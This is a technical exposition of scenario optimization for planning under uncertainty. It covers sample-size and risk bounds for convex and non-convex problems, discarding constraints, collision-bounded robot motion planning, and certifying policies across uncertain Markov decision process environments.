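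His counterexample has one variable and two possible constraints, each with probability one half. One requires x ≥ 1 and the other requires x to lie between −2 and −1. The planner draws two scenarios. Half the time it draws both constraints, and no plan can satisfy both. Otherwise it draws the same constraint twice, and its plan violates the other one, so the risk is 50%. The probability of getting a plan with a risk above 40% is therefore one half. The sum that stops at d − 1 gives 0.6² = 0.36, which is too low, while the sum that stops at d gives a valid bound of 0.84.

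The extra term appears because a problem without a solution can have d + 1 support scenarios. In the counterexample, removing either of the two conflicting constraints makes the problem solvable, so both are support scenarios although d is 1. The formulas here use the sum that stops at d − 1, which assumes that every sample permits a plan. If a sample might not permit one, d + 1 should replace d throughout. For ten variables at ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, this adds a few dozen samples to the number required. Calafiore points out that assuming that every sample permits a plan would exclude many ordinary problems, including linear programs with Gaussian uncertainty, where an extreme draw can always make the constraints incompatible.

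Even a bound that covers the cases where the drone has no plan doesn't provide one. With the ceiling at 0.8 metres and 20 sampled heights, the drone has no plan 98.8% of the time.

### Dropping some of the sampled constraints

One remedy is to draw more scenarios than necessary, then discard a few of those that most worsen the plan's objective value. Removing constraints cannot worsen the best achievable value, and may make a plan possible where there was none. The resulting plan is known to violate some sampled constraints, so the guarantee must be weaker.

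Suppose the planner discards k of the N scenarios. Calafiore's bound, which Campi and Garatti derived independently in a similar form, is

Suppose a planner draws N independent samples of the uncertain constraints, discards k of them, and solves the resulting convex program in d decision variables, and that the solution violates all k discarded constraints. Let V be the probability that this solution violates a newly sampled constraint. For a chosen risk limit ε, the probability of drawing samples that lead to a solution with V above ε is bounded by Pr(V > ε) ≤ C(k + d − 1, k) Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, k + d − 1. With k and d fixed, a sufficient number of samples is any N that brings the right-hand side down to the failure probability the planner will accept.

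The sum is now the probability of fewer than k + d heads in N tosses. The factor in front accounts for the planner's freedom to choose which scenarios to discard after seeing them all. The planner may use any rule that doesn't depend on the order of the draws, as long as the final plan violates every discarded constraint. With k = 0 the formula reduces to the 2008 theorem.

Discarding samples can greatly lower the drone's height under the belief whose 20-metre tail holds 1% of the probability. About ten of 1,000 sampled heights fall in the tail, and a drone that clears all 1,000 flies at about 18 metres on average. Its risk is at most 1.4%, with β = 10⁻⁶. If it discards the 20 tallest heights, it flies at about 0.99 metres, and its risk is at most 5.0% with the same β. Its average risk is lower than that bound, at 21/1,001 or about 2.1%. About one in 600 sets of 1,000 samples has more than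 20 heights in the tail, and in those cases the drone still has to fly above 1 metre.

To keep both ε and β fixed, the planner must draw more scenarios as it discards more. For a problem with five variables, ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁹, Calafiore gives the required number as 301 with none discarded, 577 with ten discarded and 3,430 with 200 discarded. The share that the planner can discard rises from 1.7% at 577 scenarios to 5.8% at 3,430 and 8.6% at 40,000, and it approaches ε as the number of scenarios grows. If the planner also makes the best possible choice of scenarios to discard, the objective value of its plan approaches that of the original chance-constrained problem. With 10,000 scenarios, the drone with the uniform belief can discard about 860 heights at ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶. It then flies at about 0.914 metres on average, much closer to the ideal 0.9.

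Finding the best set of scenarios to discard can take a lot of computation. There are about 10²¹ ways to discard ten scenarios out of 577, although some algorithms find the best set without trying them all. Calafiore describes two faster rules. The greedy rule repeatedly discards the constraint whose removal lowers the objective most, which typically means solving about kd + 1 programs, or 51 in this example. The other rule discards the constraint with the largest multiplier each time and requires solving only k + 1 programs. Both rules can miss the plan with the lowest objective, but the bound on the risk holds for either.

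The factor C(k + d − 1, k) is 1 for the drone, but it grows quickly with more variables. For d = 5 and k = 10 it is 1,001. Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2022), in *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints*, remove this factor by fixing the way the planner discards. The planner solves the program, discards all d support scenarios at once, solves again with the rest, and repeats until it has discarded k. If a stage has fewer than d support scenarios, the planner makes up the number from the others, following an order fixed in advance. The bound is then the binomial sum alone:

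Pr(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, k + d − 1.

In the example with five variables and ten discarded scenarios, this reduces the requirement from 577 samples to 490. The final plan also no longer has to violate every discarded constraint. The new bound is exact for some problems, so improving it would require further assumptions. One such problem is finding the shortest interval that contains a set of random numbers, where each stage discards the smallest and largest numbers left.

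The tighter bound doesn't guarantee a plan with a better objective value. Discarding in groups of d may remove constraints that barely affect the objective and keep others that affect it more, whereas the greedy rule can choose them one at a time. The scheme works best when k is a multiple of d. Romao, Margellos and Papachristodoulou (2023) extend it to other values of k in *Probabilistic feasibility guarantees for convex scenario programs with an arbitrary number of discarded constraints*. Their bound still improves on the older one, but they find that such values are likely to make the guarantee more conservative. With five variables, a planner that wants to discard six scenarios would usually do better to discard five or ten.

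## What can be guaranteed when the planning problem is not convex?

A planning problem is usually not convex when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. Each obstacle adds a choice of side, so ten obstacles can give 1,024 combinations. The convex theorem does not cover such problems. Later work instead bounds the risk by counting the sampled constraints that the finished plan depends on.

### Why the limit on support scenarios fails

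The limit of d support scenarios comes from Helly's theorem, which applies only to convex sets. Without convexity, even a problem with one decision variable can have any number of support scenarios.

Suppose a robot must leave a long corridor through one of 100 doors, exactly one of which is locked, with each equally likely to be the locked one. A ramp at the far end is always open. The only decision variable is how far the robot travels before it turns off, which should be as short as possible. One door is locked in each scenario, and the robot plans to use the nearest door that is open in every sampled scenario. If each of the first six doors is locked in exactly one sampled scenario and the seventh is locked in none, the robot heads for the seventh. Deleting any one of those six scenarios would send it to a nearer door, so all six are support scenarios, even though there is only one decision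 variable. *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, 2018) illustrates the same failure with a problem in which all six constraints are support scenarios.

The convex bound on the average risk fails too. With one variable and 200 samples, the bound d/(N + 1) is about 0.5%. But every door has a 1% chance of being locked, and the robot takes the ramp only if each of the 100 doors is locked in at least one sample, which happens in fewer than one in a million sets of 200 samples. The average risk is therefore 1%, twice the convex bound.

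For some non-convex problems, the planner can still work out a limit in advance. If a problem is convex except that some variables must be whole numbers, Campi and colleagues cite a limit of (d₁ + 1)2^(d₂) − 1 scenarios, where d₁ is the number of continuous variables and d₂ is the number of whole-number variables. A planner can represent each choice between left and right as a variable equal to 0 or 1. With ten continuous variables and ten such choices, the limit is 11,263, which is too high to be of much use.

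### Measuring the complexity after planning

Campi and colleagues therefore do not use a limit fixed in advance. The planner first solves the scenario program, then looks for a small subset of the scenarios that gives the same plan by itself. The bound on the risk depends on the size k of this subset, and the smallest possible k is called the complexity. *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2016) had introduced this approach for convex problems.

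The 2018 guarantee is that Pr(V > ε(k)) ≤ β, where

ε(k) = 1 − (β / (N·C(N, k)))^(1/(N−k)) for k < N, and ε(N) = 1.

With N = 500, β = 10⁻⁶ and k = 0, the fraction in brackets is 2 × 10⁻⁹. Its 500th root is about 0.961, so the risk is at most 3.9%. With k = 5, the fraction falls to about 7.8 × 10⁻²¹ because there are about 2.55 × 10¹¹ ways to choose five scenarios from 500. Its 495th root is about 0.911, so the bound rises to 8.9%.

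The proof counts possible plans in the same way as the older convex bound, C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d). Without convexity, nothing limits the number of scenarios that determine the plan to d, so the proof adds up one such term for every number from 0 to N − 1:

Pr(V > ε(k)) ≤ Σ C(N, j)(1 − ε(j))^(N−j), summed over j = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

The formula for ε(k) makes each of the N terms equal to β/N, so that they add up to β. A designer can divide β differently, but this changes ε(k) little. With 1,000 samples and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives ε(10) = 7.26%, and assigning all of β to k = 10 would only lower this to 6.61%.

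This argument does not depend on convexity. It requires only that the scenarios are independent, that a fixed rule turns any list of scenarios into a plan, and that the plan satisfies every scenario on the list. The guarantee also covers a solver that finds only a local optimum (a plan that no small change can improve), because the rule need not find the best plan.

This generality makes the bound looser. In the corridor with 200 samples, the robot passes about six locked doors on average before it finds one that the sample leaves open. For k = 6, the formula guarantees only that the risk is at most about 20%, although the true risk is 1%.

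The designer also cannot choose in advance a sample size that guarantees a given risk level, because k is unknown until the planner has finished. In some problems k grows as fast as N, so extra samples do not help. Campi and colleagues suggest that the designer consider both the plan's cost and its risk bound when deciding whether to adopt it. A designer who keeps drawing new samples until the bound looks acceptable must divide β among the attempts, because each one is another chance for the bound to fail.

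The complexity k is often far below any limit known in advance. In one example, a controller has eight steps to bring a system with two state variables close to its target. Each input must be a whole number from −5 to 5, and the system's coefficients are uncertain. Using 1,000 sampled sets of coefficients, the planner found inputs that brought both variables to within 0.0257 of the target in every scenario. The limit known in advance for this problem is 511 scenarios, but three were enough to reproduce the plan. With β = 10⁻⁶, the probability of ending more than 0.0257 from the target is therefore at most 3.9%. In 100 repetitions with new samples, k ranged from 3 to 7 and the bound from 3.9% to 5.9%, and the true risk never exceeded the bound.

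### A tighter bound and its conditions

Garatti and Campi (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, prove a tighter bound. It is ε(k) = 1 − t, where t is the only number between 0 and 1 that solves

(β/N) Σ C(m, k) t^(m−k) = C(N, k) t^(N−k), with m running from k to N − 1.

A computer can solve this equation almost instantly by repeatedly halving the interval that contains t. The table below compares the bounds for N = 500 and β = 10⁻⁶. The last column gives the 2008 theorem's bound for a convex problem with k decision variables.

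| Complexity k | 2018 formula | 2024 bound | Convex theorem with d = k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 3.3% | – |
| 1 | 5.1% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 8.9% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 12.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

At k = 5 and k = 10, the 2024 bound removes about three quarters of the gap between the 2018 formula and the convex theorem.

The tighter bound places more conditions on the planner. The plan must not depend on the order of the scenarios. It must stay the same when a scenario it already satisfies is added, and change when a scenario it violates is added. A solver that always finds the best plan, with a fixed rule for ties, meets these conditions. A solver that stops at a local optimum may not, because an added constraint can lead it to a different plan even when the old plan satisfies that constraint. The 2018 formula is the safer choice for such a solver.

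Earlier versions of the 2024 bound assumed that only one irreducible subset of the scenarios reproduces the plan (irreducible means that deleting any member would change the plan). This assumption, called non-degeneracy, usually holds for convex problems and usually fails for non-convex ones. Garatti and Campi show that the upper bound holds without it, but two other results do not. The convex theorem's binomial sum can fail for a non-convex problem even if the complexity never exceeds d, and the lower bound on the risk is lost. For non-degenerate problems, *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization* (2022) places the risk between two limits that get closer as the sample grows, so a high complexity is evidence of a high risk. That inference fails in the corridor, where the risk is 1% whether the robot passes two locked doors or twenty.

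*Scenario Optimization with Constraint Relaxation in a Non-Convex Setup* (Garatti, 2023) extends the non-convex theory to planners that may relax some of the sampled constraints, which helps when no plan satisfies them all.

### Why the complexity is hard to compute

In a convex problem, the scenarios that determine the plan are usually easy to spot because their constraints are active, meaning that the plan meets them with equality. Software can ignore the others. In a non-convex problem, the smallest subset of scenarios that determines the plan can include one whose constraint is inactive. For example, a robot that stops at the seventh door is nowhere near the third, but it would have stopped at the third if no scenario had locked that door.

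Counting the support scenarios, those whose individual deletion changes the plan, does not give the complexity either. With 200 samples and 100 doors, each door is locked in two scenarios on average. Suppose two scenarios lock the third door. Deleting either one changes nothing, so neither is a support scenario, but if both are deleted, the robot goes to the third door. The smallest subset must therefore include one of them, so counting only support scenarios gives too low a number and too optimistic a bound.

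Campi and colleagues propose a greedy search that avoids this mistake. The planner deletes the first scenario, solves the problem again, and restores the scenario only if the plan changes. It then does the same with every other scenario in turn. For the two scenarios that lock the third door, the search drops the first and keeps the second. The result may not be the smallest subset, but any subset that reproduces the plan gives a valid bound, and a larger one only makes the bound weaker. The main drawback is time, because the search solves the planning problem N more times, and a single non-convex problem can already be slow to solve.

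If scenarios are easy to draw, testing the plan on fresh ones can replace the search. A plan that satisfies all 250 fresh scenarios in a test has a risk of at most 5.4% with β = 10⁻⁶. Bounds based on complexity are more useful when data are scarce, because they use the same scenarios to choose the plan and to certify it.

### Uncertainty that only shifts a limit

Some non-convex problems have a structure that makes the search unnecessary. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia et al., 2026) studies constraints of the form g(x) ≤ b(θ), where x is the plan and the uncertainty θ changes only the limit. A drone that must clear 24 pylons of uncertain height has constraints of this form, even if other parts of its problem are not convex. An obstacle with an uncertain sideways position does not fit this form if the robot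 may pass it on either side, but does if the robot commits to one side before it sees the sample.

Suppose there are q such constraints. Only the strictest sampled limit matters for each one, so the planner can replace all the sampled constraints with q limits. A new scenario can make the plan fail only if it is stricter than at least one of these limits. The probability of that is the risk for the problem of finding the q limits, which is convex and has q variables. The 2008 theorem therefore applies with q in place of d, however complicated the rest of the planning problem is. The bound holds for any plan that respects the limits, even a suboptimal one, and the planner can use it to choose the sample size in advance.

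Once the planner has drawn the sample, it can often improve the 2024 bound by replacing k with the number of different scenarios that set the q limits. One scenario may set several of them. The new bound can still overstate the risk, because a plan that meets the limits with some margin also satisfies some scenarios that are stricter than the limits.

Gallo and colleagues tested the method on a scheduling problem with real electricity demand from Spain. The planner decides when to run four power generators over 24 hours and must meet the demand in each hour, so q is 24. The problem has 480 variables, of which 384 are yes-or-no choices. Computing the bound from the count took half a millisecond, while the greedy search took four hours and 33 minutes on average. The count was equal to the size of the subset the search found, or slightly larger. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶, the advance rule requires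 533 daily demand profiles. A version that collects data in stages and stops when the count is low enough needed at most 376 in each of 100 runs.

### Risk when the complexity varies

A separate problem is to find how the risk is distributed among only those samples that give a particular complexity k. Calafiore (2026), in *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification*, derives this distribution exactly for a class of problems, some of them non-convex. Let p_N(k) be the probability that a sample of N scenarios has complexity k. The average risk among the samples with complexity k is

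E[V | k] = 1 − (p_{N+1}(k) / p_N(k)) · (N + 1 − k)/(N + 1).

The reasoning adapts the leave-one-out argument for convex problems, which sets aside one of N + 1 scenarios. In the class that Calafiore studies, the plan made from the other N scenarios satisfies the omitted one exactly when the omitted scenario does not help determine the plan made from all N + 1. Both plans then have the same complexity. The probability that the plan made from N scenarios has complexity k and satisfies the omitted scenario is therefore p_{N+1}(k) · (N + 1 − k)/(N + 1). Dividing by p_N(k) gives the average probability of satisfying the omitted scenario among samples with complexity k. The corridor is outside this class because two scenarios can lock the same door.

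If p_N(k) does not change with N, the formula reduces to k/(N + 1). Otherwise k/(N + 1) can be badly wrong, even in a convex problem. Suppose a drone must choose an altitude and a sideways clearance, and each scenario sets independent random minimums for the two. With 20 scenarios, there is a one in 20 chance that the same scenario sets both of the highest minimums, which makes k = 1. In all other cases, k = 2. The simple formula gives an average risk of 4.8% for k = 1 and 9.5% for k = 2. The true average is 9.3% in both cases, because the values of the highest minimums do not depend on whether one scenario or two set them.

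Calafiore also proves that the observed complexity does not by itself guarantee anything about the risk of plans with that complexity. For any sample size, any k of at least 1 and any risk below 100%, there is a planning rule whose plans always exceed that risk when the complexity is k. The proof constructs a rule that produces complexity k, and a very risky plan, only when all the draws land in one tiny interval, which is extremely rare.

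This does not contradict the 2018 and 2024 bounds, because their β is a probability over all possible samples. The bounds can hold even if every sample with complexity k is misleading, as long as such samples are rare enough. Given complexity k, the bound fails with probability at most β divided by the probability of getting that k. In the example with whole-number inputs, k was 3 in about 5% of the samples, so with β = 10⁻⁶ the bound fails for at most one in 50,000 of those samples. A very small β therefore gives some protection even when the complexity takes an unusual value.

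### Safe Horizon MPC: planning among pedestrians

Model predictive control (MPC) means planning a few seconds ahead, carrying out the first step and then planning again. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2023) uses the 2018 formula in Safe Horizon MPC, a method for planning a robot's motion among pedestrians. The robot replans 20 times a second, and each plan covers the next four seconds in 20 steps.

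Most earlier planners limit the collision probability separately for each step and each pedestrian. To keep the total below 5% with eight pedestrians and 20 steps, they can allow only 0.03% for each combination. This is overcautious because a pedestrian who blocks the path at one step is probably still there at the next, so the same collision is counted many times. In Safe Horizon MPC, each scenario contains the movements of all the pedestrians over the full four seconds, and the plan must avoid all of them. The risk V is then the probability of hitting anyone at any time during the plan.

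A greedy search would be far too slow at 20 plans a second, so de Groot and colleagues use the formula in reverse. They take nine as the highest complexity they expect and find the number of scenarios that makes ε(9) at most 0.05. With a probability β = 0.01 that the bound fails, they need 1,237 scenarios. Any plan with a complexity of nine or less then has the 5% guarantee.

The planner still has to check the complexity, which it does while solving the problem. Its solver reaches a plan by solving a series of convex approximations, one per round. Only active constraints can affect the result of a round, so a scenario that is never active cannot have influenced the plan. The number of scenarios active at least once serves as an estimate of k, usually a high one. In 250 trials on a simple problem with one obstacle, the estimate was larger than the greedy search's result eight times and smaller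 once. With 1,000 scenarios, it took about 13% as long as the greedy search. The method requires each round's solution to satisfy that round's constraints, which standard solvers of this type can ensure.

If the estimate rises above nine, the planner returns to a plan from an earlier round that satisfied every constraint while the count was still low enough. If there is no such plan, the robot slows down. The planner also discards one scenario each time, so a single extreme prediction does not force a long detour. Discarded scenarios count towards k. On the one-obstacle problem, with ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶, allowing 20 discards raised the required sample size from 290 to 1,250.

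de Groot and colleagues ran 100 simulations with four pedestrians and estimated the collision probability of the plans from 100,000 random samples. The highest value for Safe Horizon MPC was 1.1%. A planner that allowed 5% at each step for each pedestrian reached 12.7%, far above the intended limit. Reducing its allowance to 0.25% brought the highest value down to 0.7%, and the robot then completed its task about as quickly as with Safe Horizon MPC.

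The advantage was clearer with eight pedestrians. Safe Horizon MPC's highest collision probability was 1.3%, compared with 0.16% for the step-by-step planner with the same guarantee, and its robot finished significantly faster. It used more of the 5% risk the designers would accept, though still only about a quarter. The simulations gave every planner the true distribution of the pedestrians' movements, so they did not test the effect of poor predictions. The guarantee applies to each four-second plan separately, not to a journey made up of many plans.

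### Learning the sample size from repeated planning

A robot that solves similar problems many times can learn how many samples it needs. In a method proposed by Berger and Jungers, the planner measures the risk of each plan and records it with the sample size. It then fits a Beta distribution to all the records, using one adjustable parameter as an effective complexity, so it never has to compute the complexity itself. From the fitted distribution, it calculates the smallest sample size that should keep the risk within ε with the required confidence, and uses that size for the next plan.

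In all their experiments ε is 0.1. They set β to 0.9, but their β is the confidence itself, so the accepted probability of exceeding the risk level is 0.1. For a problem with a complexity of 1, like the drone's, these settings require 22 samples.

The main planning problem is to find a path past two square obstacles in a rectangular area. The path has 100 waypoints with two coordinates each, which gives 200 decision variables. A convex problem with 200 variables could need about 2,200 samples for the same risk and confidence. But one random number moves both obstacles up or down together, so a few extreme scenarios may be enough to determine the whole path. Over 100 rounds of planning, the learned sample size settled quickly, and the risk stayed below 10% in 90% of the rounds. The method also met its target when the obstacles moved gradually from side to side between rounds, a test in which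 it gave more weight to recent records.

Berger and Jungers prove that the method works, but their proof covers only problems whose complexity is always the same. For these, the learned sample size eventually stays within one of the best possible value. The path problem does not meet this condition, so the method's good results on it come from experiments and are not guaranteed.

The method missed its target on one test problem, which was convex. The task was to minimise the sum of 400 variables subject to random lower limits. The risk stayed below 10% as often as required with one distribution of the limits, but less than 90% of the time over 1,000 rounds with another, for which the learned sample size also did not settle. Berger and Jungers attribute this to a complexity that varies widely from sample to sample. Calafiore's laws point to the same weakness, since a single Beta distribution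 generally does not describe the risk when the complexity is random.

The method also needs an accurate estimate of each plan's risk. Where no formula was available, the experiments used 10,000 fresh scenarios per plan, which gives the risk to within 2.5 percentage points with near certainty. The learned sample size does not include these scenarios. They are worth drawing when checking a plan is much faster than finding one, as in non-convex problems where the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of sampled constraints.

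## How is a policy certified for environments it has never met?

The guarantees so far apply mainly to plans, but a drone that must correct its course after a gust needs a policy. Designers can test the policy in only a limited number of environments, and they want a guarantee for the others. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, call this an out-of-sample guarantee. Some methods provide this guarantee by assuming a limit on how quickly a system's behaviour can change. Scenario theory needs no such limit, only independent samples.

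### Environments as scenarios

The standard model of a policy's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In an uncertain parametric MDP, they also depend on a parameter θ, which is drawn from a probability distribution. Each value of θ gives an ordinary MDP, called an environment. For a drone, θ might describe the wind on a particular day, so each day is one draw.

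The wind conditions θ stay fixed for the day, but individual gusts still vary from flight to flight. The policy's performance in an environment averages over these flights. It might be the probability of reaching the goal without a crash. The risk of a policy π is the probability that its performance J in a new environment falls below a promised level L:

risk = Pr(J(π, θ) < L).

Suppose a short route has three narrow gaps, and at each one a drone has a probability θ of hitting the side. The drone's chance of success is then (1 − θ)³. A detour has one gap, but the drone has a 10% chance of running out of battery on the way, so its chance of success is 0.9(1 − θ). At θ = 0.02 the short route is better, at 94% against 88%. At θ = 0.2 the detour is better, at 72% against 51%. If θ exceeds 0.2 on 5% of days, then at a risk of 5% the guaranteed chance of success is 72% for a policy that takes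 the detour and 51% for one that takes the short route.

With the detour, the drone can fail on up to 28% of its flights even on a day that meets the promise, so a risk of 5% does not mean that it fails on 5% of them.

### Building the policy from the sampled environments

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, treat the search for a policy as a scenario program. They draw 200 environments, whose transition probabilities they know exactly, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case performance across them. They then bound the policy's risk by counting the support scenarios, which here are the environments whose removal would change the policy.

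The policy may choose its actions at random, which can help when it must work in several environments. If the left-hand route is blocked in some environments and the right-hand route in others, and the drone cannot tell which, a policy that always goes left has a worst-case performance of zero, while one that tosses a coin succeeds half the time in every environment. A policy that remembers earlier states could do even better on the sample, but Rickard and colleagues warn that it may overfit, so they search only for policies without memory.

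Rickard and colleagues' algorithm starts with a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability. It finds the sampled environment where the policy performs worst, adjusts the action probabilities slightly to improve performance there, and repeats. The environments that tie for worst at the end count as the support scenarios. This count is valid only if the problem is non-degenerate. The researchers assume it is, although non-convex problems such as this one are often degenerate. Their evidence that the algorithm settles on a solution is only experimental.

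With β = 10⁻⁵, the risk bounds ranged from 14.7% to 100% across the test problems. On three versions of a drone problem, the policies had guaranteed success rates of 10% to 44%, with risk bounds of 16% to 44%. Their measured risks were about 7% to 10%. Each of these policies took 16 to 26 hours to compute.

A simpler way to build the policy gave even weaker bounds. It replaces each transition probability with the interval between its lowest and highest values in the 200 environments, then finds the best policy for the worst case within all the intervals. This is very cautious, because it allows for wind that pushes the drone left in one place and right in another, even if no real day has both. Every environment that sets an end of any interval can affect the policy. In a model with thousands of transitions, nearly every environment sets at least one, and the bound on the risk was 100% in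 every problem except a toy model. The measured risk was never above 1.7%, so the policies were safe relative to the low performance guaranteed for them, but counting scenarios could not show this.

Rickard and colleagues also tested an earlier method by Badings and colleagues, which had a risk bound of only 5.6%. That method computes a separate best policy for each sampled environment and guarantees that some policy will meet the promised level in a new environment. Using this guarantee requires knowing the day's θ and computing a new policy for it. When Rickard and colleagues instead used a policy computed for a different draw of θ, it missed the promised level in 75% to 80% of the drone environments.

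### Testing on held-out environments

The alternative is to finish the policy first and then test it on environments that were not used to build it. Suppose a team draws 300 new environments, measures the policy's performance in each, and promises performance at least as good as the lowest of the 300 results. The risk that performance in another environment falls below this level can exceed ε only if none of the 300 environments is among the worst fraction ε for this policy, which has probability at most (1 − ε)³⁰⁰. At ε = 3% this is about one in 10,000, so the team can be 99.99% confident that the risk is at most about 3%.

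The calculation is the same as for the drone's altitude, with the promised level as the only decision variable. The complexity is therefore at most one, and the bound would be the same whether the policy had two parameters or was a neural network with a billion.

The bound can be tighter even without extra data. If Rickard and colleagues had built a policy from 100 of their 200 environments and tested it on the other 100, the bound at β = 10⁻⁵ would have been 10.9%, compared with 14.7% in their best case. But the policy might have been worse, because it would have learned from only half the environments.

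A team can also compare 100 finished policies on the same held-out set. If it divides an overall failure probability of 1% equally among them, the bound for whichever policy it picks is still about 3%.

### When the sampled environments are unknown too

The calculation for 300 environments assumes that the team can measure performance exactly. In practice, the team can observe only a limited number of runs in each environment. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) extends the held-out guarantee to this case.

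The experiments start with 600 sampled environments and use half of them to train the policy. One training method estimates an interval for each transition probability, merges the intervals from all the training environments, and finds the best policy for the worst case. The other, robust meta reinforcement learning, repeatedly adjusts the policy to do better in the worst training environment. Training needs no guarantee of its own, so it can use estimates that work well in practice but have no proven error rate.

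The method records trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, in each of the 300 verification environments. If an action moves the drone off course in 1,000 of 10,000 trials, the estimated probability is 10%. The method then widens this estimate to an interval that should contain the true value. The intervals for an environment must all be correct at once with probability at least 1 − γ, so each of its n unknown transitions gets an error probability of γ/n. With γ = 10⁻⁴ and 100 transitions, the interval in this example runs from about 8.6% to 11.6%. A hundred times as many trials would make it about ten times narrower at the same confidence level, which the designer fixes in advance.

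An algorithm called robust dynamic programming then finds the policy's worst performance under any transition probabilities inside the intervals. It repeatedly updates the value of every state, each time using the least favourable probabilities that the intervals allow. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the result is a lower bound on the policy's true performance in that environment. The lowest of the 300 lower bounds becomes the promised level.

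The method also works with lower bounds obtained in other ways. For example, a team could run the policy 10,000 times in an environment and count successes. If it succeeded 71% of the time, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on the error of an average) would give a lower bound of about 68.9% at γ = 10⁻⁴. This approach does not require a model of the states, but it usually applies only to tasks with a time limit.

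Knowing how the transitions are related can make the intervals much more informative. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, consider a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable channels. At each position, its chance of getting a message through is a known weighted sum of the two unknown reliabilities, so a trial at one position also provides information about the others. The method keeps only the reliability values that are consistent with every interval. On the smallest version of this problem, separate intervals from 100,000 trajectories placed a policy's chance of success between 0% and 79.7%. Linking the intervals through the shared parameters narrowed the range to between 48.8% and 51.5%, using the same data. If no parameter values are consistent with every interval, the assumed relationship is probably wrong.

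### Combining the two layers of uncertainty

The guarantee can now be wrong because the 300 environments were unrepresentative or because some of the lower bounds were too high. Schnitzer and colleagues cover both possibilities with one overall failure probability, η, which they set to 1%.

The guarantee requires only K of the 300 lower bounds to be valid, because requiring all of them would miss the 99% confidence target. Each bound may fail with probability 10⁻⁴, so the guaranteed probability that all 300 are valid is only about 97%. At least 299 are valid with probability 99.956% or more, which leaves 0.956 percentage points of the 1% allowed failure probability for the chance that the sample was unrepresentative.

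The price is that one of the 300 environments may have a true performance below the promise. The theorem covers this by treating the promise as if the planner had discarded one scenario. In general, the bound ε on the risk solves

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, N − K, = Pr(at least K bounds are valid) − (1 − η).

The designer can try every K and keep the smallest ε, because K does not depend on the data. The formula gives about 2.2% with K = 299 and about 2.8% with K = 298. Schnitzer and colleagues report 2.7%, close to the value for K = 298.

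A more direct argument gives a tighter bound if the team collects data in the same way in every environment. The 300 lower bounds are then independent draws from one distribution, so with 99% confidence, the lower bound for a new environment has at most a 1.52% chance of falling below the promise. If the new environment's true performance is below the promise, its lower bound must be too, unless that bound is invalid, which adds at most 0.01 percentage points. The total is about 1.5%, nearly the same as if the team had measured every performance exactly.

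### Excluding the worst environments

A few unusual environments can make the promised success rate very low. Suppose a drone succeeds on at least 70% of flights on ordinary days but only 20% on stormy days, and 1% of days are stormy. A verification set of 300 days contains three stormy days on average, so if the team promises the lowest result, the promise is usually 20%. If the team excludes the five lowest results and promises the sixth lowest, the promise is usually about 70%.

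Excluding verification environments weakens the bound on the risk, as discarding scenarios does. In Schnitzer and colleagues' tests with 300 verification environments, the bound rose from 2.7% with none excluded to 5.2% with five and 7.5% with ten. The team must fix the number of exclusions in advance or divide η among the numbers it tries.

In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the designer instead starts by choosing a performance level, then counts the sampled tasks whose lower bounds fall below it and uses the count to bound the risk. This suits a team that must meet a fixed requirement, such as a 70% success rate.

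### Bounded and measured risk

Schnitzer and colleagues tested their method on six standard problems, with up to a million trajectories in each environment. They used 300 verification environments for each problem except the communication protocol Firewire, for which they used 150. They then estimated each policy's true risk from 1,000 new environments. The table shows the better policy for each problem, with no results excluded unless stated.

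| Problem | True worst performance in the verification set | Promised level | Bound on risk | Measured risk | Bound / measured risk with ten excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone (chance of success) | 0.711 | 0.710 | 2.7% | 0.3% | 7.5% / 5.7% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (chance of success) | 0.595 | 0.590 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 7.5% / 4.6% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle (chance of success) | 0.785 | 0.777 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 7.5% / 3.3% |
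| Betting game (expected coins) | 30.78 | 30.65 | 2.7% | 0.5% | 7.5% / 2.6% |
| Chain (expected steps, lower is better) | 127.2 | 128.0 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 7.5% / 5.4% |
| Firewire (probability, lower is better) | 0.1946 | 0.1967 | 5.5% | 0.4% | 14.6% / 8.1% |

The guaranteed levels are close to the true worst performances, so estimating the transition probabilities weakened the guarantees only slightly here. That took 300 million trajectories, a million in each of 300 environments.

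The measured risks are between 5 and 14 times smaller than the bounds, mostly because the bounds must hold with 99% confidence. As with the drone's altitude, the average risk is at most 1/(N + 1), or 0.33% for N = 300, which is about what the tests found. With ten results excluded, the average rises to about 11/301, or 3.7%, and the measured risks are much closer to the bound.

A policy can have low risk and still perform poorly. For the semi-autonomous vehicle, robust meta reinforcement learning produced a policy with a 0.02% chance of success in the worst environment, compared with 78.5% for the policy trained on intervals. Both received a risk bound of 2.7%, each for its own guaranteed level of performance. Reinforcement learning did better on the chain problem, with 127 expected steps compared with 485 for the interval method. Certification works the same way for either policy, so a designer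 can try both.

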